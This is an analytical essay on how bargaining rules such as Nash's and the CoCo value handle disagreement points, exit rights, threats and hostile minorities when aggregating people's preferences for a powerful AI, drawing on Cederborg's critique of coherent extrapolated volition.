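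In the main set of cases where the two methods disagreed, 116 of 216 answers followed the product and 37 followed the sum when participants saw only numbers. Adding a bar chart designed to favour the sum, by giving the option with the larger sum the larger area, strengthened the preference for the product, and the figures became 165 and 26. The answers based on numbers alone deserve less trust, because even when both methods recommended the same proposal, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, not much better than the one in three expected from guessing.

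Moore and colleagues gave every group the same fixed disagreement point, so their participants never had to say where the bargaining should start. In the medical example, suppose that the two groups who could save 101 dollars were already sure of saving 50 without any agreement. The three groups would then gain 1, 51 and 51 dollars from the unequal proposal, and 51, 1 and 1 from the equal one, so the product rule would now choose the unequal proposal. A designer would want to know whether people would still find the rule's choice fair, which the study didn't test.

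### Raising one's own payoff or lowering another's

The formula for transferable payoffs shows how much a party can gain by moving the disagreement point. If party i raises its own disagreement payoff by 1, it starts with 1 more unit, but the surplus to be shared shrinks by 1, so it receives pᵢ less from the surplus. Its net gain is 1 − pᵢ. If it lowers another party's disagreement payoff by 1, the surplus grows by 1 and party i gains pᵢ.

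With equal weights, L's share rises from 3 to 3.5 whether its own disagreement payoff rises from 2 to 3 or R's falls from 6 to 5. If L's weight is 0.1, it gains 0.9 by raising its own disagreement payoff by 1, but only 0.1 by lowering R's by 1. R, with a weight of 0.9, gains more by lowering L's disagreement payoff than by raising its own by the same amount.

A small group should therefore focus on becoming self-sufficient, by saving money, acquiring land or developing its own AI. A large group gains more by preventing others from becoming self-sufficient. It might buy the land they would need, or push for a ban on rival AI systems on safety grounds, which might be valid.

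None of this adds to the 10 units. If L spends 0.4 to raise its disagreement payoff by 1, L gains 0.1 overall and R loses 0.5. If a rule rewards such spending, the parties will do a good deal of it before the bargaining starts.

When many parties bargain, an attack on one of them mostly benefits bystanders. If ten groups have equal weights and one destroys a unit of another's disagreement payoff, the victim loses 0.9 and each of the other nine groups gains 0.1, so the attacker gets a ninth of what the victim loses. But a group that could hurt all nine others by 1 unit each would gain 0.9, which makes the power to do widespread damage valuable even to a small group.

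When the parties cannot transfer payoffs, a tiny group can win outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens with two options and lotteries between them. Suppose a group with 99% of the weight prefers A to B by 1 point, while a group with 1% prefers B. Without a deal, the large group would be 100 points worse off than under B, and the small group would be as well off as under A. The Nash rule then picks B. The large group has 99 times the weight, but going from B to no deal would hurt it 100 times as much as going from A to B, while the small group would do no worse without a deal than by giving in.

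A monastery that would be content in a world without the AI could be in the small group's position if everyone else badly wanted a cure for ageing. The rule would give the monks leverage even if they made no threat and had no idea how strong their position was.

### Where the point could be

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three places to put the disagreement point. The first is each party's worst case, the lowest payoff that any available option would give it. Anyone who can add an option can move this point, even if nobody would ever choose that option.

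In an example from their draft, a grant-maker is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans do. Cash transfers to the poor score 10 on both views. Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals scores 15 on the view that includes animals and 9 on the humans-only view. In the same order, leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0, and a fourth proposal, to inject rats with random chemicals, scores −50 and 0.

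Nobody would fund the fourth project, the rat experiments. Yet with equal credence in the two views, the Nash rule picks disease eradication if that project is not among the options and cash transfers if it is. Adding it lowers the worst case for the animals' side from 10 to −50, which weakens the bargaining position of the side that most opposes it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer to find the worst case among only those options for which no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. This excludes the rat experiments.

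The repair matters more for a powerful AI, which could do appalling things to almost anyone. If all of those things count as available options, the people who could suffer most start bargaining from the lowest point. But the repair still keeps every party's favourite outcome as an option, even one that others would find terrible.

The second candidate is the random-dictator point, what each party could expect from a weighted lottery over delegates, as in the parliament of Newberry and Ord. Greaves adopts this point in the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* and finds that, oddly, the Nash rule returns the lottery itself when there are only two options. Under this rule, someone 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong, should eat it with 90% probability.

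Something similar happens to L and R if the AI can divide the 10 units in any way and each side, as dictator, would take everything. With equal weights, a random dictator gives each side an expected 5 units, which leaves nothing to gain from bargaining. Bargaining from the worst case, where each side starts with 0, also gives each side 5. R would do better to leave and have 6. If L's weight is 0.1, both disagreement points give L 1 unit, and L would do better to leave with 2. Neither disagreement point depends on what people could have elsewhere.

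Whoever sets the weights can move the random-dictator point, and so can anyone who changes what a delegate would do with total power. A delegate who would use that power to hurt people lowers those people's starting points. The point is also undefined when a party has several equally good favourite outcomes and the others care which one it picks. Kofi, the fisherman who wants only to be left alone, might be equally happy as dictator whether the rest of humanity flourished or starved. The designer would have to decide how Kofi breaks the tie, and that decision would affect everyone else's starting point.

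The third candidate is a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. For an AI project, this could be the world in which the AI never runs. People can move this point by changing that world before the bargaining starts, and how much they would gain follows from the formula already given. A designer could prevent this by using the state of the world on a past date, before anyone knew it would matter. That would lock in the distribution of wealth and power on that date, and people would argue fiercely about which date to choose.

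Kaczmarek and colleagues add a fourth candidate that looks more like an exit right. Each party starts with a share of the resources in proportion to its weight, and the disagreement point is what happens if each spends its share as it likes. The parties can make any deal that leaves them all better off than that. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this Moral Marketplace Theory, because it resembles trade between people who already own things.

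In their example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favors creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people. The utilitarian delegate would spend half of Jane's savings on fertility treatment, and the anti-natalist delegate would spend the other half on contraception. The effects cancel out, so both score 0. Both delegates also approve, less strongly, of bed nets against malaria. If Jane gives everything to bed nets, each scores 3, and the Nash rule recommends this option.

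A party that wants nothing from the others keeps its share under this approach. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of George. He is mostly confident in a common-sense morality that permits him to buy his dream car, but he has some sympathy for a demanding utilitarianism that would have him give the money away. The utilitarian delegate has nothing the common-sense delegate wants, so the common-sense delegate declines to deal. Kofi would be protected in the same way if he could fish with his own share of the resources.

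A proportional share is harder to manipulate than a worst case because nobody can increase their share by preparing for the talks. But the fertility case shows that what one party does with its share can cancel what another does with its own. If a party would use its share to frustrate its neighbours, their disagreement payoffs fall and its bargaining position improves. Proportional shares therefore need rules about what people may do to one another with them.

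### Whether people have a real "no deal" outcome

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, because the theories do not really bargain. A designer can only choose the disagreement point that gives the most sensible results. People might seem different, since they really do fail to agree.

Before the AI runs, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if its funders and the governments involved could not agree. The project might collapse, a smaller group might carry on, or a rival might finish first. Nobody knows which outcome would follow, and each party has reason to describe the one that suits it. Even a government that doesn't expect to manage well alone may claim that it would.

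Inside the extrapolation, the delegates' situation is much closer to that of the moral theories, because the delegates are parts of a model and the AI is already running. If they fail to agree, the system does whatever its designer specified. A safe shutdown would return everyone to a world without the AI's help, which strengthens whoever would miss that help least, such as the monastery. A default in which the AI only protects everyone's basic interests would weaken the monastery's position, because the others would have less to lose.

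The exit terms have the same effect on a living person who wants to leave once the result is known. If she leaves, what she has will depend mostly on what the AI lets her keep. Her "no deal" outcome will be real, but the people who write the terms create it and are responsible for it.

### Stalled talks and walking away

So far the disagreement point has been 2 units for L and 6 for R. These are their outside options, the payoffs they get by walking away. While talks are merely stalled, each party may get something quite different.

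Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticize economists for using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula. Their analysis of how bargainers should behave implies that an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more to a bargainer than what they would get without it. If one bargainer is about to get 5 units, threatening to leave for 2 won't get them more, because the other knows that leaving would make them worse off.

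Suppose both sides get 0 if talks stall. With equal weights, each party would get 5 of the 10 units if neither could leave. R's outside option of 6 is better than 5, so R has to get 6, and L gets 4. L's outside option of 2 has no effect because it is less than 4. Treating the same 2 and 6 as disagreement payoffs gave L only 3.

| How the rule treats the payoffs of 2 and 6 | L's share with weight 0.5 | L's share with weight 0.1 |
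|---|---|---|
| As disagreement payoffs | 3 | 2.2 |
| As outside options, with stalled talks paying 0 | 4 | 2 |
| It ignores them, because nobody may leave | 5 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.1, the right to leave raises L's share from 1 to 2, which is what L could have had alone, and no further. If the rule instead treats the payoffs from leaving as disagreement payoffs, L gets 2.2.

Treating exit as an outside option also changes the incentive to prepare for it. With equal weights, L gains nothing by improving its option from 2 to 3, because it already gets 4. R would gain one unit by improving its option from 6 to 7, twice what it would gain if exit were the disagreement point. This removes the reward for empty threats but increases it for credible ones, so it does little to discourage a state already close to building its own AI.

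The remaining weak point is what each party gets while talks are stalled. A party that can make delay comfortable for itself or painful for others, for example by deliberate obstruction, has moved the true disagreement point. Delegates inside a model have an advantage over living negotiators here, because they need not experience delay at all, and a designer can give them equal payoffs during a deadlock that nobody can change.

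The experimental evidence is mixed. Binmore and colleagues tested their prediction, and it performed well against the conventional one. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that talks would break down and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Bargainers without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Differences in behaviour did tend to follow the predicted differences, so the theory predicted the direction of changes better than the outcomes themselves.

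These results matter most for living people who negotiate the terms in advance. The designer can program the delegates to follow the outside-option rule, but the people they represent may still feel cheated if they think a good alternative entitles them to a better deal.

People might also leave in groups. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) start from conditions much like Nash's and add one about scaling up payoffs. If the rule picks one of two outcomes and no threat rules out either, there must be some way to scale up every party's payoffs, with the threats unchanged, so that the rule still makes the same pick. They prove that a rule meeting all the conditions must subtract disagreement payoffs before multiplying, and that it can use a group's threat of leaving only to rule out divisions the group would reject.

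Three groups, A, B and C, have equal weights and 12 units to divide. Each gets nothing in a deadlock or if it leaves alone. A and B could make 9 units by leaving together, but no other pair could make anything. Without that threat, each group would get 4. If A and B left, they could have 4.5 each. They will leave only if both gain, so giving one of them 4.5 is enough to keep them from leaving. The rule might give A 4.5 and B and C 3.75 each.

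B would want to offer A 4.6 units to leave with it, and keep 4.4. Ray and Vohra exclude this offer by requiring any breakaway group to divide its payoffs by the same rule as everyone else, which here means equally. A designer can impose that rule on delegates. But two governments planning to leave together could agree to any split they liked, so persuading them to stay would take 9 units in total, leaving C with 3.

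## When the disagreement point rewards people who want to harm others

In the examples so far, the parties harm one another only to improve their own position. But some people want others to fare badly even if they would gain nothing from it. When a bargain starts from the random-dictator point, this preference gets them better terms even if nobody makes a threat.

Cederborg illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. A small number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic and that the AI should hurt heretics as much as it can. Every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so the example doesn't depend on faulty extrapolation. The delegates vote as if the outcome will be drawn by lottery from their votes, so each vote for the maximum punishment seems to carry a small chance of bringing it about.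 The fanatics would trade that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates fear the maximum so much that most of them agree and vote for the lesser punishment.

The lesser punishment can still be appalling, because the heretics only have to prefer it to a small chance of the maximum punishment. A powerful AI could presumably devise something far worse than almost any punishment a person could describe.

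Under Bostrom's rule, the lottery never takes place, but the other delegates believe it will and will make concessions to avoid it. Bostrom wants to exclude blackmail, but that does not help, because the fanatics' delegates are not bluffing. They would vote for the maximum punishment if nobody offered them anything.

In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg adds two less extreme cases. In one, a man who wants everyone else punished will settle for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The worse the punishment he wants, the bigger the bonus he can get. In the other, half of the heretics are willing to convert. They escape punishment by converting and voting to let the AI hurt the other half, who are not part of the deal.

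### How much 1% of humanity could take

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in the note he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that, compared with nothing, Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the parliament bargains from the random-dictator point, he writes, these people "can steal the entire future". He considers this more than enough reason to bargain from a different point.

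To check the claim, give everyone else a payoff of 1 if they get the whole future, 0 if they get nothing and −100 in Hell. The random dictator comes from the other 99% with probability 0.99 and from the hostile 1% with probability 0.01. Everyone else can therefore expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing. They would accept a deal that gave the hostile 1% everything, as long as it spared them Hell.

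That is the worst deal they would accept, and they might get a better one. The asymmetric Nash rule selects a particular deal. The calculation that follows is neither Yudkowsky's nor Cederborg's. Suppose the whole future is worth 1 and the parties can divide it in any way. Let p be the hostile group's share of the population and its weight in the bargain. Let H be the harm it would do to everyone else if it decided alone, which is 100 in Yudkowsky's example.

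In the lottery, the hostile group gets everything with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its disagreement payoff is p. Everyone else's is (1 − p) − pH. The two add up to 1 − pH, so a deal that avoids Hell creates a surplus of pH. The group takes a fraction p of that surplus on top of its disagreement payoff:

group's share = p + p × pH = p + p²H

With Yudkowsky's numbers, this is 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.02. The hostile 1% gets 2% of the future, which is twice its share of the population but far from the whole future. A small group does badly under this formula because it has little chance of being the dictator and little weight when the parties divide the surplus.

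| Harm (H) the 1% would do | What everyone else expects from the lottery | Most that the 1% could demand | What the Nash rule gives the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | everything | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | everything | everything |

So Yudkowsky's claim is right about which deals the others would accept, and in his example the Nash rule would give everyone outside the hostile group 98%. But the hostile group still gets everything once the harm reaches 9,900. Beyond that, the formula leaves everyone else with less than nothing, which corresponds to Cederborg's lesser punishment. The threshold is much lower for a larger hostile group. If 10% of people were hostile, a harm of 90 would be enough, so Hell as Yudkowsky describes it would give the hostile group the whole future.

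The formula probably understates the group's share, because it assumes that the group would be just as happy owning everything whether or not it also hurt everyone else. If the group would prefer to hurt them, it expects more from the lottery and can hold out for a larger share.

Cederborg and a commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* disagree about how large H could be. The commenter argues that human preferences have limits, so the maximum punishment and the lesser one would be almost equally bad for a heretic. The fanatics could then gain very little by giving up the first for the second. The commenter compares the thought experiment to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which someone extracts money with an enormous promise or threat that has only a tiny probability of being carried out. Cederborg replies that one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is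 not tiny in that sense. He also expects a punishment designed by a very capable AI to be much worse than any a human could comprehend.

Limiting how bad things can get helps only if the limit is low. If the worst possible outcome were as far below nothing as the best is above it, H would be 1 and the hostile 1% would get 1.01%. Yudkowsky assumes "negative skew", meaning that resources that could produce 1 unit of good for someone could instead produce 100 units of harm. Most people would probably agree that a century of torture is worse than a century of bliss is good, but nobody knows by how much.

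### Whether the hatred would survive reflection

The delegates represent people as they would be with more knowledge and self-understanding, which might remove their hatred. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, one of the feuding families in *Romeo and Juliet*, but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone else wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are good. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

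*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* makes a related argument about powerful people. It argues that the traits of a dictator, a ruthless chief executive or a scammer would not make someone so bad at reflection that extrapolating his values would be worse than extrapolating those of a random non-human mammal. This claim is modest, and the essay allows that people might diverge radically from one another as they reflect.

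Reflection could make a large difference without reforming everybody. Suppose it changed the minds of 99% of the hostile 1%, so that only 0.01% of humanity remained hostile. With a harm of 100, they could demand at most about 1% of the future, and the Nash rule would give them barely more than 0.01%. But if the AI could do a harm of 100 million, they would get everything even under the Nash rule. The hopeful argument therefore works only if reflection reduces the number of hostile people enough to offset how badly a powerful AI could hurt everyone else.

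Cederborg's fanatics are a hard case because punishing heretics is central to their morality. New facts might change their minds about who is a heretic without changing their view of what heretics deserve.

Reflection could also make some people more hostile. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, whom nobody could tell apart in an ordinary political conversation. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says the same, but he really wants other people to have the right morality, and he assumes they would if they were better informed. When Jeff learns that most people would go on eating meat even after full information and long reflection, he can no longer excuse them as ignorant, and he decides they deserve punishment.

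This seems like a serious problem for anyone who relies on extrapolation alone. Extrapolation will probably remove hatred that rests on mistakes, but it will also reveal which disagreements do not rest on mistakes.

### Taking away the lottery

The most direct fix is to tell the delegates that the option with the most votes wins. A tiny group of fanatics would then have no chance of deciding the outcome, so nobody would need to make concessions to them.

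In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg objects that this gives any solid majority complete power. He considers voting rules that meet the Condorcet criterion, which requires an option to win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their preferred option wins every one-on-one vote, no matter how little they care about it or how much the other 49% do.

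A majority could get an unpopular minority persecuted just by agreeing that the minority should suffer, other things being equal. Agreement about everything, which is hard to imagine among eight billion people, would not be necessary. Whatever plan was proposed, the majority would prefer a version that also hurt the minority, so that version would win. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war and the limits on what elected officials can do deter a majority that barely cares about persecuting people. A powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the majority risking or giving up anything.

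With the lottery in place, the same majority would back down at once. But the fear of losing the lottery, which protects the 49%, also gives bargaining power to minorities who want to harm others.

A designer could instead add up everyone's scores for each option, without any bargaining. Since people's scores have no common scale, one method first rescales them so that each person's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Cederborg points out that this hands control to Bob, a man who gives the highest score to one option and the lowest to all the others. Most people would be nearly satisfied with many outcomes and nearly as unhappy as possible with many more, so their scores are already well spread out. Since all but one of Bob's scores are the same, the rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and everything else.

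With N options, that gap becomes about √N. If everyone else rated half of the options best and half worst, each person's gap would be only 2. An AI choosing among 10²¹ options would let Bob outvote about 16 billion people, twice the world's population, even if his favourite was the worst possible outcome for all of them.

### Requiring that nobody ends up worse off

The AI safety researcher davidad suggested keeping the lottery but limiting what the winner may choose. The random dictator could pick only from options that leave nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence, and so could not choose to hurt heretics.

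Cederborg argues that with billions of people, this leaves nothing to choose from, because whatever a powerful AI might do, even if it did nothing, somebody would think it made things worse. A fanatic might think that an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is evil, and that having no AI is better than having an evil one decide the fate of the world. He would reject every option that spared the heretics and any heretic would reject the rest, so two such people are enough to rule out every option.

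One reply is to compare each option with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that the fanatic can't object just to its existence. But people can deadlock the AI without hating anybody. Suppose two followers of the ancient Egyptian religion want the AI to rebuild a temple, but one insists on the older temple and the other on a newer one built from the same stones. If each would rather the AI did nothing than build the other's temple, it can build neither, and it can't do anything else that would leave the stones in ruins.

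The requirement in effect gives each of eight billion people a veto, and some of them will not consent whatever they are offered. An AI with no permitted options would do nothing, which is at least safe, but this means two stubborn people could deprive everyone else of a cure for ageing.

If the fanatics would accept compensation, the requirement leaves some options open, but it rewards hatred in another way. A commenter gave Cederborg an example in which an AI can produce 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. The fanatic resents each cake that goes to a heretic as much as he enjoys one of his own. Giving him 11 cakes and each heretic one would leave everybody better off than with no cakes, because his enjoyment of 11 cakes outweighs his resentment of the heretics' nine.

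The Nash rule with equal weights would choose this division. If the fanatic felt no resentment, the rule would give all ten people two cakes each. His hatred therefore gets him nine extra cakes, although he poses no danger to anyone. Starting from a world without the AI protects people from being made worse off than they would be in that world. This protection is valuable, but people may still have to give a hostile person a larger share so that he accepts their gains. It also depends on how good the world without the AI would be. If a rival's AI would otherwise have killed everyone, even a miserable life might count as an improvement.

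### Ignoring hostile preferences

The AI could ignore hostile preferences. Arbital's fallback partly does this by leaving out people's uncaring decision-making. A narrower filter would discard only wishes for someone to suffer.

A filter like that would miss many harmful preferences. One person might want heretics to undergo a particular ritual because the world seems better ordered that way, without caring whether it hurts. Another might want the AI to be righteous, and believe that a righteous AI would punish heretics. Neither wants suffering for its own sake, but both would vote for options that cause it, and others would still have to make concessions to them to prevent it.

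Cederborg's rule lets Steve block most preferences about himself, which usually avoids the need to classify motives. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, almost any common-sense reading of this rule removes the threat of the maximum punishment, so the heretics no longer have to vote for the lesser punishment.

The rule's exception for preferences that express concern for Steve's well-being must be defined carefully. An inquisitor who burned heretics to save their souls would claim to act out of concern for them. Better knowledge might correct his beliefs about souls, but the designer would still have to define well-being, and Steve might disagree with that definition.

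The rule also changes what kind of AI this is. Cederborg imagines a man, Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants, just as strongly, for the AI to change him so that he stops liking it, and nobody has views about autonomy. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but an AI that gave him a real say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both. He would give up doing what the group wants, because a group is a different kind of thing from its members and what is good for it need not be good for them.

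Real people have views about autonomy, so they might, on reflection, leave Dave alone anyway. But then his protection would depend on what billions of others turned out to think. Cederborg argues that the designer should build the protection in from the start, and that seems right, at least for preferences as invasive as wanting to change somebody's mind against his will.

### Exempting everyone from harm

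The right to leave, which let people put pressure on others in the earlier examples, can also protect them from pressure. Suppose every person has an exemption from harm that holds even if the lottery picks a fanatic. H is then 0, the formula p + p²H reduces to p, and the hostile 1% gets 1% of the future. Everyone else can expect 0.99 from the lottery, so they have no reason to offer the hostile group more than that 1%.

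This repair keeps the lottery, which protects minorities against a solid majority. It restricts the AI's actions rather than people's preferences, so the designer doesn't have to find out who is hostile. Unlike the requirement that nobody ends up worse off, it doesn't let a person veto a plan merely because she dislikes what the plan does for others.

The exemption would have to apply automatically, because small children and uncontacted tribes cannot ask for it and many people don't know that somebody hates them. The delegates would also have to know about it, because their fears matter more in the parliament than what would actually happen. Gaps in the exemption matter most when the possible harm is extreme. If the AI could do a harm of 100 and the exemption prevented nine tenths of it, the hostile group would get 1.1%. If the AI could do a harm of 100,000, the same exemption would leave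 a harm of 10,000, and the group would get everything.

Cederborg doubts that rules of this kind can hold once an AI wants to hurt someone, because a clever AI could get around them by attacking whatever that person cares about. In the lesser punishment in his thought experiment, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI hurts heretics without having to touch them. For each heretic, it creates 10¹⁵ new minds, designed so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then torments those minds.

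A commenter on the post suggested letting people erase all knowledge of themselves from others' minds, and forbidding any outcome that includes someone who does not consent to being there. Cederborg replied that the fanatics object on principle to leaving heretics unpunished, whether or not they remember any, and that the AI could carry out the lesser punishment even if the heretics were no longer around. He would therefore protect people earlier, when the AI adopts preferences about them.

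Some of these gaps can be closed. If the exemption also covers every mind the AI creates, the AI cannot torment new minds to hurt a heretic. It also cannot hurt her by harming her children or friends, because they have their own exemptions. But it could still hurt her by destroying things she loves that have no minds, such as a forest, a language or a shrine.

The exemption cannot cover everything that anyone cares about. Tomasz, the monk, might care deeply that human beings go on ageing, and could then forbid the cure for everyone. A better rule would forbid the AI to destroy a forest in order to hurt Ruth, but would let it clear the forest for some other reason after weighing her objection. Because this rule depends on the AI's reasons, a fanatic could try to disguise his own by asking for the forest to be cleared to make room for a road.

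The exemption therefore works better together with Cederborg's rule than in place of it. An AI that has never taken on a wish to hurt Ruth has no reason to look for gaps in her exemption. If a disguised wish gets past the rule, the exemption still limits what the fanatic can do to her, and so how much she would concede to stop him.

Both rules disadvantage the fanatics, because other people can have the AI act on what they care about most and the fanatics cannot. Cederborg concedes that someone who wants everybody to suffer has no reason to find his argument convincing. The fanatics might refuse to take part on these terms. If they do, an exemption that binds only the AI will not protect anyone from what the fanatics can do themselves.

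## Threats to leave and do damage

People who hate nobody may still threaten harm if the threat gets them better terms. So far, L could only join the common plan or leave quietly. Leaving quietly gives L 2 units and R 6. Suppose L can also leave and obstruct, as a government might by cutting off the chips or electricity that everyone else's project needs. Obstruction takes effort, which leaves L with 1 unit, and it reduces R to 1 unit as well.

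L has no reason to obstruct for its own sake, because leaving quietly is worth 1 unit more. But if the bargain starts from 1 unit each, there are 8 more to share, and splitting those equally gives L 5 units instead of 3. As long as R gives in, L never has to obstruct and lose that 1 unit.

With equal weights, the formula for transferable payoffs becomes

L's share = 5 + (L's disagreement payoff − R's disagreement payoff) / 2

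L ends up 4 units behind R by leaving quietly but level with R by obstructing. L therefore gains from any threat that would hurt R more than it would hurt L.

Unequal weights change this, because a party with little weight gains little by lowering another's disagreement payoff. If L's weight is 0.1, threatening to obstruct gives L 1.8 units, less than the 2.2 it gets with a quiet exit.

Even when exit is treated as an outside option, L can gain by threatening to obstruct. That treatment held L to 4 units, but if L will obstruct whenever either side walks away, R's outside option falls from 6 to 1 and L gets 5.

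### Nash's threat game and the CoCo value

Nash's 1950 rule takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the rule to cases where threats matter. Each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. These two choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the 1950 rule. Each party picks its threat for its effect on the final division, even if it would hate to carry it out. In the example, R can only carry on alone, so L compares 3 with 5 and chooses obstruction.

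Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that Nash's solution and its main rivals agree when two parties can make side payments, and give a simple way to calculate that solution. Each party starts with half of the largest total they could produce together. They then imagine a contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, and whoever would finish behind pays half the gap to the other. The result is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

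In their example, two hot-dog vendors can each work at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. They would make the most, $680, if the better earner worked at the beach and the other at the airport, so each starts with $340. In the contest, both would go to the beach, where the better earner would make $300 and the other $100. The other vendor therefore owes the better earner half of that $200 gap, which leaves the better earner with $440 and the other with $240. In practice, the better earner takes the beach and pays the other $160 to work at the airport.

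Equal shares would give L and R 5 units each. R can refuse the common plan, so in the contest L effectively chooses only how to leave. If L could only leave quietly, it would finish 4 units behind R and have to give R 2 of its 5 units, leaving it with 3. By obstructing, L finishes level with R and gives up nothing, so the CoCo value gives L 5, as Nash's threat game does.

The vendors' threats seem harmless because both would go to the beach anyway if they couldn't agree. L's threat is different, and *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, explains why the CoCo value still rewards it. If one party acquires an option that is worth nothing to it but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value gives the first party an extra $500. Parties who expect to divide things this way will look for ever nastier ways to hurt one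 another, just so they can threaten to use them.

Kalai and Kalai show that only the CoCo value meets all five of their conditions. Diffractor rejects one of these, that an extra option never reduces its owner's payoff. Kalai and Kalai find it natural for an arbiter to reward people, or at least not punish them, for revealing more of their options, since this helps to find the largest total payoff. That makes sense when the extra option is a better place to sell hot dogs. Diffractor's counterexample is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If he gets a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably expect him to swerve some of the time. Similarly, R might pay a lot to someone who couldn't help obstructing, but that doesn't justify paying L, who could leave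 without obstructing.

The CoCo value also assumes that L would carry out its threat, although by then L would do better to leave quietly. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining as a series of offers with a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment to threats, and recovered the standard results only by adding further assumptions. But Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts.

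A designer can avoid the contest inside the extrapolation by giving the delegates no way to obstruct, but living people can still cut off the supply of chips.

### Counting only what L would do anyway

If R couldn't respond to threats, L would have no reason to make any. If talks failed, L would leave without doing damage, because that gives it 2 instead of 1. Starting the bargain from that outcome brings L's share back to 3.

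Elhauge (2015), in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes this kind of test for American law. He calls a threat contrived if the person would not have taken the threatened action had it been impossible to threaten it. If a supplier's costs have risen so much that he will stop delivering anyway, he is giving a warning, which benefits both sides because they can agree on a new price. If he would have kept delivering, forbidding the threat leaves the original contract in place.

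Under Elhauge's test, a credible threat can still be contrived. For example, a supplier who would lose money by stopping for good may still withhold deliveries one day at a time, and each day the buyer may find it cheaper to pay than to wait. So the fact that L has found a way to commit itself is not enough reason to allow its threat.

Diffractor suggests a similar rule, in which each party's fallback must be its best response to the other's. Often several pairs of fallbacks satisfy this rule. In the game of Chicken, either driver can go straight while the other swerves, and neither would then gain by changing his choice alone, so the parties would first have to bargain over which pair to use. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a group could get on its own, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

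The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people. He held that nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by making another party worse off, unless they had to do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. By "worse off" he means worse off than without any interaction. R would have 6 without L, so L may leave quietly but may not obstruct R, and an equal split again gives L 3.

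The two approaches agree about obstruction but differ in other cases. Suppose L could save money after leaving by dumping its waste on R's land, so that L would get 3 units and R would get 2. L would do this anyway, so the threat isn't contrived, but the dumping makes R worse off than if L had never existed.

Now suppose L maintains a sea wall that protects both of them. If L leaves and keeps up the wall, they have 2 and 6. If L leaves and abandons it, they have 1 each. L would keep up the wall for its own benefit, so the threat to abandon it is contrived. But R would have had no wall without L, so Gauthier's rule seems to allow the threat.

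| What L threatens | Payoffs to L and R if L does it | L's share, counting only what L would do anyway | L's share under Gauthier's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To obstruct R | 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| To dump waste on R's land | 3 and 2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| To abandon the sea wall | 1 and 1 | 3 | 5 |

Gauthier also has trouble explaining why purely self-interested people should accept his limit before they have agreed to anything. A designer can avoid this difficulty by imposing the limit on the delegates. But the limit also requires working out how the rest of humanity would have fared if a large country had never existed, which is harder.

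### Threats and ordinary refusals

Obstructing R and abandoning the sea wall have the same payoffs, but most people would probably judge them differently. Whether L may stop maintaining the wall seems to depend on whether R has a right to L's work, which the payoffs don't specify.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the same point about extortion and trade. In both, one side gives the other something it wants, and both end up better off than if the deal had failed. They differ in the default, meaning what each side would have done otherwise, though the essay describes this notion as vague. Its example is a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency. If an egoist would by default walk past, the law threatens to make him worse off unless he helps, so technically it is extortion. Most people support such a law because they expect to be better off with it.

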